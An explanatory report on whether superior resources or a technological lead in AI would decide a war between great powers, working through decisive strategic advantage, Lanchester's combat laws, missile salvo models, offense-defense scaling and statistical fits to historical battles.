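# Resources or technological lead: which would decide a conflict between powers armed with advanced AI

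## The question and what would count as an answer

A state that relies on artificial intelligence (AI) in war can be stronger than its rivals because it has more resources or better technology. Often the same state has both, which leaves little to argue about. Strategists and AI researchers disagree about which side would win when one has more resources and the other has better technology.

Suppose two such rivals go to war. The larger power has three times the computing capacity, electricity and factories of the other. The advanced power has AI models a year ahead of anything the larger power can build, and somewhat better weapons, which those models helped design. Which power wins?

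The question is too vague to answer as stated. "Prevail" might mean shooting down a squadron or ruling the world, and nobody can say offhand how many extra factories would make up for being a year behind in AI.

### What it would mean to prevail

The most ambitious meaning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Mateusz, who examined the idea in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that people who want the United States to race for advanced AI seldom use Bostrom's term but mean the same thing by decisive military superiority.

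The words "and other" let factories and territory count alongside inventions, so the definition does not favour either of the two imagined powers. It also concerns an ability, whether or not anyone uses it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project gains this ability at 30% or more, even in a future that resembles the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster. He left open whether the project would use it. The advantage required also depends on the date. As the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

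Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes a test that is easier to apply. Under this test, a power has the advantage if it can, alone, stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it keeps developing, and if it could plausibly bring itself to do so. Bostrom, by contrast, separated having the advantage from being ready to use it. Pimpale illustrates the willingness condition with an engineered disease that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might regard as a winning weapon but a democracy could never use.

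Most wars are about much less than this, and three lesser outcomes are easy to mistake for domination.

One kind of victory is winning a battle, or a run of battles, by destroying or driving off the forces the enemy has fielded. In 2026 the United States struck targets in Iran more than 13,000 times in 39 days and dominated the skies. Yet according to *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), in Foreign Affairs, the Iranian regime was still in place in June and still controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

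Winning a war takes more, because the enemy has to give up what it was fighting for or lose the means to go on. Mateusz lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars that the United States lost despite being far stronger than its opponents. Calling Iraq a loss is a little harsh, since the invasion removed Saddam Hussein's government within weeks. But the trouble came afterwards, when the Americans tried to decide who would govern and their superior weapons were little help.

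Disarming a nuclear rival is a different task again. A state that has lost every conventional battle can still destroy the winner's cities if its nuclear weapons survive. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike *second-strike capability*. According to Pimpale, retaliation deters only as long as the victim's leaders can and will order it, enough weapons survive to carry it out, and the attacker cares about the kind of damage it would do. An attacker who could reliably remove any one of these conditions would have little to fear from the other side's arsenal. Whether AI could help an attacker do that is a separate question that needs a long discussion.

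Because even a disarmed rival can rearm, lasting domination requires the winner to hold its position against every later challenger, including ones with technology that does not exist yet. The early atomic age is a useful case because the United States was, for a few years, the only country with atomic weapons. In the online reading group on Bostrom's chapter that Katja Grace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence 7*, two participants argued over whether this monopoly had been a decisive strategic advantage. One thought that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, replenished its small stock of bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance, and dominated the world. The other replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a great deal of territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have answered by overrunning the rest of Europe. History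 cannot settle this because the United States never launched such an attack. Some senior American officers advocated a preventive war, as Pimpale recounts, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll, and the opportunity passed once the Soviet Union had bombers and missiles of its own.

Winning a war is also well short of dominating the world. A power might be sure of eventual victory but only with heavy losses, or it might merely get better terms in negotiations. Mateusz distinguishes both from the outcome that advocates of racing hope for, in which the winner can impose its values on other countries without unacceptable moral harm and keep them in place for the long run. An edge in AI could be valuable without being enough to achieve that outcome.

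### What AI runs on

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, together with a fairly short program that uses them. Developers produce the weights by *training*, an enormous computation that gradually adjusts the numbers until the model does well at its tasks. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or steer a drone, is *inference*. Training and inference both need *compute*, the computing power that specialised chips provide, and the chips need electricity.

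Training a leading model is expensive, but its developer only has to do it once. The result is a file of weights, which the owner can load onto as many chips as are available. Each copy works separately, so a state with enough chips could have millions of them writing software, planning supplies or designing aircraft at the same time. A spy who steals the file needs only chips and power to use the model.

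AI performance depends on methods as well as compute. As researchers find better methods, the same performance takes less compute, which is called *algorithmic progress*. Its rate can be used to convert a lead in time, roughly, into an amount of hardware. Suppose a year of better methods cuts the compute needed for a given model to a third. Then the larger power in the example, with three times the chips, can match its rival's model by using more compute, and the two advantages cancel. If a year of better methods cuts the requirement to a tenth, the larger power doesn't have enough chips to match it.

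In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that Western laboratories' lead over China in methods might within a few years be worth a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. This forecast assumed that China did not steal the methods, which Aschenbrenner thought it would do unless the laboratories greatly improved their security.

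The last idea is the *intelligence explosion*, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some experts think this would decide the contest. In their view, once AI systems do most or all AI research, the supply of human researchers no longer limits progress, and whoever has the best systems improves fastest. The leader's advantage would then grow at an increasing rate, and a small head start could become a lead that nobody can close.

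The automated researchers in this scenario, however, are copies of a model, and they need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. The advanced power would have better researchers but the larger power would have more of them, so the question of whether resources or a technological lead would be decisive applies to AI research too, before anyone has built a weapon. Believers in the explosion reply that AI could relieve a hardware shortage by designing faster chips and speeding up their production. They and the sceptics disagree about, among other things, how quickly it could do so.

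The speed of the whole process also matters. Pimpale argues that many early writers imagined an AI going from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, leaving everyone else far behind. Current systems need long training runs, and Pimpale expects the same progress to take months or years. Several projects could then be advancing at the same time, with none far ahead.

### Quantity, quality and the moving line between them

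In this report, *quantity* is the amount of resources a side can use: compute, energy, factories, territory, people, weapons and running copies of AI systems. *Quality* is how much one unit achieves, such as a missile, a soldier or a copy of a model. A *technological lead* is how far one side's best technology is ahead of the other's, measured in time or performance.

The same lead in time can mean a small or large lead in capability, depending on how fast technology is advancing. When progress is slow, fighter aircraft that are a year more modern than the enemy's are hardly better. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead would be worth more than a ten-year lead at the old pace.

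Quantity and quality are also interchangeable, because a state can use the same chips for training, to get a better model, or for inference, to run more copies of the model it has. It can change the allocation from month to month. The larger power could spend a season catching up in quality, then use its threefold advantage to run three times as many copies of an equally good model. It might not manage that many if the advanced power's better methods had also produced a model that needed less compute to run.

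Weapons also blur the line between resources and technology, because a better model may design a cheaper drone or run a more productive factory, turning a lead in quality into an advantage in numbers. Aschenbrenner's version of a decisive lead depends partly on robots building more robots, which would give the leading side billions of drones as well as the best ones. On a smaller scale, software that can fly a combat aircraft removes the need for a pilot, along with the training, life support and ejection seat. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of a study by the research organisation RAND, reports an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as an uncrewed fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The two aircraft are far from equal, but a side that can buy four or five uncrewed fighters for the price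 of one crewed fighter can use its better software to build a larger air force.

Technology can also make it easier to field large numbers of weapons. Cheap weapons used to be inaccurate, but they no longer are. War on the Rocks describes an era of "precise mass", the political scientist Michael Horowitz's term for accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. Such weapons might suit the side with fewer resources. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think that large numbers of cheap, uncrewed, *attritable* systems, which their owner can accept losing, could help the United States deter or defeat a major power whose forces outnumber its own.

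The distinction is still useful, but a comparison has to specify what it counts and when. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report on economic competition, Tobias Sytsma (2026) separately considers how good each side's AI is, how widely the side uses it, and how much hardware the side has. One of these gaps can close while the others remain. A shorter summary of the report gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose efficient methods narrowed the gap in capability: a country that catches up in that way still has fewer data centres, and may still use its models less.

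### Three positions

Aschenbrenner holds that a modest lead in quality is enough to decide a conflict. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991, and in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of a few months might be enough. Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold even against a rival with nuclear weapons.

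Burdette and colleagues (2026) favour numbers in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, the RAND study behind the ScienceBlog account. They calculate that a large force of good-enough aircraft can beat a small force of excellent ones, and they advise the American military to look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass", along with deception, delegated command and resilience to cyberattack. According to ScienceBlog's summary, the advantage may go to the side that reorganises itself best, which need not be the side with the best algorithm.

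Critics of the AI race doubt that either advantage easily becomes decisive. Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" than China would not let the United States subjugate it, and that nobody knows whether AI can provide a larger advantage soon enough to matter. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* argues that if AI systems keep causing accidents, countries that cope well with them could overtake the countries that led at first.

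These positions are largely about different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Burdette and colleagues' calculation is about forces that meet in battle. Aschenbrenner writes about disarming a rival and then dominating it, and Mateusz about whether a country could achieve that domination without intolerable losses. Someone could consistently believe that superior numbers win air battles, that a long enough lead in AI would still upset the nuclear balance, and that neither advantage would let one country run the world.

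### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has fought a war between powers that both had highly capable AI. AI helped the American military synthesise intelligence, rank targets and assemble plans for its strikes on Iran, and *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), in Foreign Policy, also lists Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela among the places where AI has had a part in real operations. The way AI was used in Iran is very different from a war in which each side's AI keeps creating new problems for the other side to solve.

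Each kind of evidence addresses a slightly different question, and different kinds bear on different outcomes. Statistics of past battles and wars cover many real fights, but humans did the fighting and the inventing. Famous cases of technological mismatch show what a gap in weapons can do once it exists, and studies of how innovations spread show how long such gaps tend to last. Recent wars have involved cheap drones and some AI, but the states using them are mostly not each other's technological rivals. Experiments can measure whether many runs of a weaker model match one run of a stronger model, but on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where there is no opponent.

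Measurements of the United States and China show which has more chips, more power and better models at present, but not how much those advantages would matter in a war. Economic models address whether a lead grows or fades. Sytsma's model assumes, among other things, that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can deploy it reliably. Sytsma complains that the wider debate often relies on "competing intuitions", and someone building a model at least has to state theirs. Evidence on nuclear retaliation is even scarcer, since no state has ever tried to disarm a nuclear-armed rival by force.

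Mathematical models of combat are the most direct attempt to measure numbers and quality on the same scale. They use the size and effectiveness of each side's forces to calculate which side has forces left at the end. The results apply only to battles, and only to those that fit the models' assumptions.

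## Mathematical models of combat

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote two equations for a battle between two forces that shoot at each other until one has nothing left. They need only four numbers: each side's initial number of units and the rate at which one of its units destroys the enemy's. Lanchester meant them for air combat and also applied them to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, concedes that a large modern simulation will predict a battle much better if its many assumptions are correct. The small model's advantage is that anyone can follow how the numbers determine the winner.

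### The square law

Suppose the larger power has L aircraft in the air and the advanced power has A. Every aircraft can see its enemies, aim at one, and switch to another as soon as the first goes down. An aircraft of the larger power destroys k enemies per hour. An aircraft of the advanced power destroys q times as many, so q measures its advantage in quality. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

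dL/dt = −qkA

dA/dt = −kL

Here dL/dt is the rate at which L changes, and the minus signs mean that both forces shrink. Finding the winner doesn't require following the battle hour by hour. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time, and k disappears as well:

dL/dA = qA / L

Rearranging gives L dL = qA dA. Integrating both sides, which amounts to adding up all the small losses since the battle began, gives

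L² − qA² = constant

The expression on the left stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, A can reach zero but L cannot, because the expression could not be positive with L at zero. The larger power therefore wins, and the square root of the expression is the number of aircraft it has left. If the expression is negative, the advanced power wins. This result is called the *square law* because a force's fighting strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number.

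The sides are evenly matched when L/A = √q. The *break-even ratio*, the numerical superiority that cancels an advantage in quality, is therefore the square root of that advantage. A side with twice as many units can match an enemy whose units are four times as good. In MacKay's example, one side has twice the numbers and the other has units three times as effective. The more numerous side wins because the ratio of fighting strengths is 4 to 3 in its favor.

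Numbers count twice because an extra aircraft adds firepower and also gives the enemy one more target, so the aircraft around it last a little longer. A better gun only adds firepower. But an aircraft that is twice as deadly and twice as hard to destroy has a q of 4, which is worth as much as doubling the force.

### The linear law

Lanchester thought that ancient battles had worked differently. A swordsman fights one opponent at a time, and the extra men behind him have to wait their turn. If a battle is a series of duels in which the better side kills q opponents for every man it loses, then dL/dA = q, and integrating gives

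L − qA = constant

Under the *linear law*, fighting strength is quality times numbers, without the square, so an army whose soldiers are q times as good breaks even against one q times its size. If its soldiers are nine times as good, it can beat any army less than nine times its size, whereas under the square law it would lose to one slightly more than three times its size.

Artillery fired blindly into an area follows the same law for a different reason. It hits more targets when the area holds more of them, so each side's rate of loss is proportional to the product of the two sides' numbers: dL/dt = −qkAL and dA/dt = −kAL. Dividing the first equation by the second again gives dL/dA = q. An extra unit still adds firepower, but it no longer draws fire away from its neighbours, because the shells that hit it would otherwise have landed on empty ground.

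MacKay also presents Bracken's general version, in which the exponent can be any number α and the quantity L^α − qA^α stays constant. The break-even ratio is then q^(1/α). The square law has α = 2 and the linear law α = 1. Real battles may have exponents between these values or outside them, and analysts who have fitted α to battle records disagree widely about its value.

### Three hundred aircraft against 950

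The RAND study by Burdette and colleagues, published in January 2026, applies the square law to an air battle. According to ScienceBlog, the calculation pits 300 excellent autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper ones and gives the excellent fighters a 9-to-1 edge in lethality. That ratio is RAND's estimate for the Me 262, the German jet fighter of the Second World War, against the propeller-driven American P-51D. The table shows the calculation under both laws.

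| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the 300 | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 9 × 300 = 2,700 |
| Strength of the 950 | 950² = 902,500 | 950 |
| Winner | The 950 | The 300 |
| Winner's aircraft left | √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304 | (2,700 − 950) / 9 ≈ 194 |
| Cheap aircraft lost per excellent one lost | 2.2 | 9 |

According to ScienceBlog's article, the cheaper force wins "every time", which is true only under the square law. In the last row of the table, 300 excellent fighters face 950 opponents, and the article's figure is nine enemies destroyed for each excellent fighter lost. Under the square law, this ratio would hold only if the two forces were equal in number. Here more than three enemies are shooting at each excellent fighter, so the 300 start by destroying fewer than three aircraft for each one they lose, and they do worse as the battle goes on. If they kept up nine for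 one however badly they were outnumbered, they would be fighting under the linear law and would win easily. Using a *loss-exchange ratio* (the enemy's losses divided by one's own) from combat records as q therefore requires knowing the relative size of the two forces in those fights.

The example is also very close to the break-even point, which is 900 aircraft for a ninefold edge. If Bracken's exponent α replaces the square, the 950 win only if α is above about 1.91, so the fight has to follow the square law almost purely.

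According to ScienceBlog, RAND's analysts suggest that a ninefold edge in quality is probably about the largest any side can get against a sophisticated rival. If so, a power that can field more than three times as many aircraft as its rival would win any square-law air battle. But one pair of aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for such a limit, particularly if AI speeds up weapons research. Against a 25-fold edge, a power would need five times as many aircraft to break even.

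### When the better weapon costs more

So far the sizes of the forces have been given in advance. In practice a state chooses between a few expensive weapons and many cheap ones, so price matters as much as performance.

If two states spend equal budgets, one on cheap units and the other on better units that cost c times as much, the first gets N units and the second gets N/c. Under the square law, the better force wins only if q(N/c)² > N², where q is the effectiveness of a better unit relative to a cheap one, so q must exceed c². Under the linear law, q must exceed only c. At RAND's price ratio of 4.7 between the crewed J-20 and a simple robotic fighter, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective under the square law, and 4.7 times under the linear law, to be the better purchase.

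The supposed ceiling of nine falls between the two thresholds. The price of 300 crewed fighters would buy 1,410 robotic ones. At a ninefold disadvantage in quality, the robotic force wins under the square law with about 1,085 aircraft left, but loses under the linear law, with about 143 crewed fighters surviving. The smaller robotic force of 950 would cost a third less than the crewed fighters. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team thinks a side that relied on mass used to have to spend more in total to overcome better weapons, but that AI changes this because the side might spend less with robotic aircraft. Part of the saving comes after the purchase, since a force can store robotic aircraft for years, much like missiles, and test them occasionally.

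However, these thresholds mix evidence from different aircraft. The figure of nine comes from a German jet against an American propeller fighter, and the figure of 4.7 comes from comparing a modern crewed aircraft with a robotic one. No one knows how many robotic fighters a J-20 could destroy.

Even so, military purchases have long favoured quality. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* cites a 1979 study in which the American defence official Norman Augustine found that each new generation of fighters cost more than the last, with costs rising roughly tenfold every 20 years since 1910. On an equal budget, a fighter that costs ten times as much as its predecessor must be a hundred times as effective to be worth buying under the square law, but only ten times as effective under the linear law.

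The formula q > c² implies that, in a square-law fight, halving an aircraft's price has the same effect as quadrupling its effectiveness. If a power can use its lead in AI either to halve the price or to double the effectiveness, halving the price is therefore worth twice as much.

Either power could also mix the two kinds of aircraft. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is its average quality times the square of its total number. Suppose the owner of the 300 excellent fighters adds 300 cheap ones. The cheap ones alone would have a strength of only 90,000, but the combined force has a strength of 1,800,000, against 810,000 for the excellent fighters alone. Spending the same money on 64 more excellent fighters would raise the strength to only about 1,190,000. The cheap aircraft are valuable mostly because they draw fire, and adding 31 of them would be enough for the force to beat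 the 950 instead of losing to them. All this assumes that the enemy shoots at both kinds indiscriminately. An enemy able to pick out the excellent fighters would shoot at those first, and most of the benefit would be lost.

### What changes the law

The square law holds only while everybody on each side can fight at once. A smaller, better force should try to prevent that, most directly by fighting the enemy one part at a time. In MacKay's example, the more numerous side loses if its opponent can fight its two equal halves one after the other, and the opponent finishes with nearly 60% of its force. Dividing a force into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by N.

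In the air battle, the 950 aircraft would lose to the 300 if they attacked in two waves of 475, and about 200 of the 300 would survive. Even a small delay is enough to change the result because the battle was so close. If 898 of the 950 fight to the end and the remaining 52 arrive afterwards, the 300 win with ten aircraft left. Getting 950 aircraft to the same place at the same time depends on planning and communication, and a lead in AI might help one side to do it or help the other to prevent it.

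MacKay describes tanks concealed at the edge of a wood, which can aim at an enemy that has to fire back blindly. Blind fire is less effective when the targets are more spread out, so hiding the same number of tanks in twice the area halves their losses from each shell. The defenders keep the benefits of aimed fire, but because they are scattered, an enemy that learns where they are can attack them separately.

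A third case needs no hiding. MacKay supposes that a small, technologically superior force meets a huge one, and that the larger side cannot bring its numbers to bear: however many aircraft it has, each superior fighter comes under fire from only one at a time. The superior side finds targets easily at first and less easily as they run out. In the notation above, with L₀ for the larger side's initial numbers, the equations become

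dL/dt = −qkA × (L/L₀)

dA/dt = −kA

With RAND's numbers, by the time the superior force has shrunk from 300 to 150, the larger one has fallen from 950 to about 229. MacKay warns that at some point all the larger side's remaining units will be able to join in, and the square law will take over. If that happens here, the 150 still beat the 229 and keep about 129 aircraft. So even in open combat with aimed fire, the linear law may apply for long enough to let a superior force win. This seems most likely for a faster aircraft with longer-ranged missiles, which can choose when to engage and when to leave.

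Analysts can obscure the separate effects of numbers and quality by combining them too early. MacKay criticises the practice of counting a tank as, say, 30 soldiers and then squaring the total, because this squares the tanks' quality as well as their number. Regrouping units consistently does not change which side wins. If the basic unit is a swarm of ten drones instead of a single drone, there are a tenth as many units, but each is ten times as deadly and takes the enemy ten times as long to destroy. The result changes only if the ten drones fight better together than they would separately.

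### Missiles and saturation

Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of fire in which each bullet or shell does a little damage and cannot be intercepted. A single anti-ship missile, however, may disable a ship, and the ship can shoot it down. In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, Hughes (1995) treated missile battles between ships as exchanges of salvos and offered the model as a way to compare fleets of equal cost.

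Three numbers describe a ship: how many missiles it fires in a salvo, how many incoming missiles it can stop, and how many hits it takes to put it out of action, which Hughes called its staying power. The number of ships the enemy loses equals the number of missiles it fails to stop divided by the staying power of one of its ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combats Equations* (1991) gives this as one of three laws of salvo warfare that Hughes's student Jeffrey Cares drew up.

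In a hypothetical battle, an advanced fleet of three ships meets a larger fleet, and both fire at the same moment. Each advanced ship fires ten missiles, can stop eight, and sinks after two hits. Each ship in the larger fleet fires four missiles, can stop two, and also sinks after two hits.

| Ships in the larger fleet | Missiles it fires | Missiles that get through | Advanced ships sunk (of 3) | Larger fleet's ships sunk |
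|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 0 | all 6 |
| 7 | 28 | 4 | 2 | all 7 |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 36 | 12 | 3 | 6 |

Six ships do no damage, because they fire 24 missiles and the advanced fleet can stop exactly that many. Eight ships are enough to destroy it. Neither of Lanchester's laws has such a threshold, since under both every extra unit does some damage. In a missile battle, extra ships may make no difference until their missiles saturate the defence, and then immediately make a large one. The threshold depends on the quality of the advanced ships. If each could stop 12 missiles, the larger fleet would need more than nine ships to score a hit.

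Timing matters even more. If the advanced fleet finds its enemy first and fires before the enemy can reply, it can beat ten ships without being damaged, because the five that survive the first salvo are too few to saturate its defences. If the larger fleet has 11 ships, seven survive and go on to win. If the larger fleet fires first, eight ships can sink all three advanced ships without loss. Better sensors, or AI that interprets their data faster, could therefore be worth several ships to either side.

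Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, recounts that Hughes set out to argue for fewer, more capable ships but found the opposite. When one ship's salvo can sink several others, concentrating power in a few ships is dangerous, and a weaker but dispersed fleet can destroy a stronger one if it strikes first. Davis applies the same reasoning to land combat. A drone that flies to its target is a salvo weapon, and Davis calculates that a single operator can send six at a tank, one after another, before the tank is close enough to shoot back.

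Davis's battlefield therefore has two zones. At a distance, where drones can find and hit any large formation, Hughes's equations apply and troops should spread out. Close to an objective, once the attackers have suppressed the enemy's drones, Lanchester's equations apply and troops need to concentrate quickly. This is awkward for a power that relies on numbers, because its troops have to cross the outer zone dispersed before their numbers can give them an advantage.

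### When both sides have more

AI and robotics may give both powers many more weapons at once. Under Lanchester's laws, doubling both forces would not change the winner. But in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models (*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, 2019), such growth first helps the attacker and later the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion has a front with several points where the attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops, but only a limited number can usefully fight at one point. In the case Garfinkel and Dafoe plot, there are ten points, and the attacker needs two soldiers for every defender at the point of attack. Suppose that at most 10,000 soldiers fit at one point. If both armies have 10,000 soldiers, there are 1,000 defenders at each point. The attacker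 sends everyone to one point, loses 2,000, and gets 8,000 through. With 20,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker strikes two points and gets a total of 12,000 through. With 40,000 on each side, the total falls to 8,000, and with 50,000 nobody gets through, because each point has 5,000 defenders and it takes all 10,000 attackers who fit there to wear them down.

In this model, an attacker with 150,000 soldiers also fails against those 50,000 defenders, because no more than 10,000 attackers can fight at any one point. Better troops would still help. If the attacker needed only 1.5 soldiers per defender, 2,500 would get through at every point it attacked. But the model has only one round, and a larger army could respond by sending a second wave. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that adding rounds would usually preserve the general pattern, but had not explored this in depth.

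They find a similar pattern in hacking. Suppose a system contains ten undiscovered flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently and with equal effort. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. When each side has found one flaw, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. When each has found five, the attacker has 2.5, and when each has found all ten, it has none. Better automated search would thus help attackers at first and defenders eventually, unless programmers add new flaws faster than defenders find the old ones. The defender benefits sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

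Missile defence probably lacks the second phase. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping a missile and the defender fires two at each. A quarter of the missiles get through on average, so ten missiles produce 2.5 hits and a hundred produce 25, even though the defender also has ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever put up enough interceptors to leave no gaps, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might close the gaps, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several intruders in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "far from certain". Until drones can do this, larger swarms on both sides favour the attacker.

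### What the equations leave out

All these models start with forces already in place. They include a larger power's factories only through the number of weapons it has at the start, so they understate the factories' value in a long war. The 304 aircraft that survive RAND's battle are not much use if the enemy can build a few hundred excellent ones before the next battle. Lanchester's equations can include reinforcements, and MacKay also shows how to include support. If support units raise the effectiveness of the fighting units in proportion to the number of supporters per fighter, half of the force should be in support. On that assumption, a side that spends nothing on repair, fuel and communications wastes the drones it sends to the front.

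The equations also leave out command. The square law assumes that every aircraft always has a target and never wastes a missile on one that a neighbour has already destroyed. That is a demanding assumption for 950 aircraft in a crowded sky, and it may take software that assigns the targets to make it approximately true. The cheap force would then depend on rather good AI, and a rival that could jam its communications might push the battle back towards the linear law.

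In these models, quality also stays fixed throughout the conflict. In a war that lasts for months, each side studies the other's weapons and changes its own. Davis compares this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where one has to run hard just to stay in place. If the larger power learned enough to halve a ninefold disadvantage in quality, it would need about 2.1 times its rival's numbers instead of three under the square law, and 4.5 times instead of nine under the linear law. The advanced power might, however, be learning faster.

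Real forces seldom fight to the last unit. Suppose that in RAND's square-law battle both commanders would withdraw after losing 30% of their aircraft. The side with 300 aircraft would reach that point first, but by then the side with 950 would have lost 26%. If the larger side's commander had been willing to lose only 25%, the larger side would have withdrawn first. In this example, willingness to take losses is at least as important as the difference in strength, and commanders may accept far heavier losses when their aircraft have no pilots.

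It is hard to know in advance which law a battle will follow. The Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that studies historical combat, complains that military modellers have very little empirical knowledge of how real combat works. The winner in the calculation for 300 aircraft against 950 depends on an exponent, and only records of actual fighting can show which exponents are realistic.

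## Statistics of battles and wars

In RAND's example, the 950 cheap aircraft beat the 300 excellent ones only if fighting strength grows almost as the square of numbers. Analysts have been trying to find the true exponent from the records of real battles for more than a century. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) traces the search back to M. Osipov, who analysed many historical battles for a Russian military journal in 1915. Osipov arrived at the square law for small battles but preferred an exponent of 3/2 for large ones, because a big army's casualties seemed to depend partly on its own size. Most later estimates for land battles are below 3/2.

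### The exponent on land

Bracken's general version, as MacKay sets it out, lets a side's losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters, and leaves the strength of both effects open:

dL/dt = −qk A^p L^s

dA/dt = −k L^p A^s

The exponent p measures how much the number of shooters matters, and s measures how much the number of targets matters. The letter q still stands for the advanced power's advantage in quality, though MacKay uses it for the exponent called s here. The exponent α, which sets the weight of numbers relative to quality, is 1 + p − s. An analyst with daily records of both sides' numbers and losses can look for the values of p and s that fit them best.

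| | p | s | α | Quality advantage that cancels threefold numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Linear law (blind fire) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hartley's fit | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 1 | 0 | any |

(MacKay's paper gives the linear law an exponent of 0, evidently a misprint, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.) Under the logarithmic law, each side loses a fixed share of its own force every day, however many enemies it faces, so the more effective side wins even when outnumbered.

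In Hartley's fit to a range of battles, the exponent is 0.70, so doubling a force's numbers makes it only 1.6 times as strong, while doubling its quality makes it twice as strong. The larger power's threefold advantage in numbers would then make up for enemy weapons at most a little over twice as good as its own. Oddly, s is larger than p in this fit, meaning that a side's losses rose faster with its own numbers than with the enemy's.

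The most detailed land data come from two battles of the Second World War, the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the battle of Kursk in 1943. Analysts disagree even about the same battle. Bracken used ten days of the Ardennes data and favoured the linear law. In *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), R. D. Fricker used the whole campaign, added air sorties and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain that such studies disagree because many combinations of exponents fit the data about equally well and none of the standard laws fits well.

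How badly the linear, logarithmic and square laws fit the losses at Kursk depends on which troops are counted. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the daily variation in losses that a formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. According to Pincombe and colleagues, Lucas and Turkes got an R² of only about 0.1 for all three laws. Lucas and Dinges counted only the troops who were fighting on each day, and got 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law.

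Lucas and Dinges then divided the battle into four phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, fending off a counterattack or withdrawing. All three laws now reached about 0.8, but so did a formula that ignored troop numbers and used only the average losses in each phase. Once an analyst knew what the two armies were trying to do on a given day, knowing their size added almost nothing.

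Pincombe and colleagues also tested the laws by comparing ratios. If the square law held at Kursk, the Soviets should have lost fewer soldiers per German casualty on days when they had relatively more troops in action. They lost more, and the correlation between the ratio of forces and the ratio of losses was 0.70. One explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting, so expected losses determine how many troops they send. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders do this but doubt that it explains the whole pattern.

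The weight of small-arms ammunition that the Germans used each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, correlated closely with Soviet losses (0.89). From the fourth day on, German ammunition use was unrelated to the number of German soldiers. The linear law may therefore be roughly right when firepower is measured by ammunition used, but wrong when it is measured by the number of soldiers, because many soldiers don't fire on a given day. Whether the number of drones would be a better guide to firepower than the number of soldiers depends on how many drones can find targets.

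The square law's main success is Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American marines took from a Japanese garrison in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) cites a recent re-analysis in which the square law reaches an R² of 0.99. The logarithmic law reaches 0.94 and the linear law 0.90 on the same data, and the daily records cover only the American side, so the result is less impressive than the 0.99 suggests. Still, Iwo Jima fits Lanchester's assumptions better than Kursk does, because the island was small, the fighting hardly stopped and the garrison could not retreat. A review of early tests, republished by the Dupuy Institute, suggests that the equations may work while forces are continuously in combat and fail over long battles with pauses.

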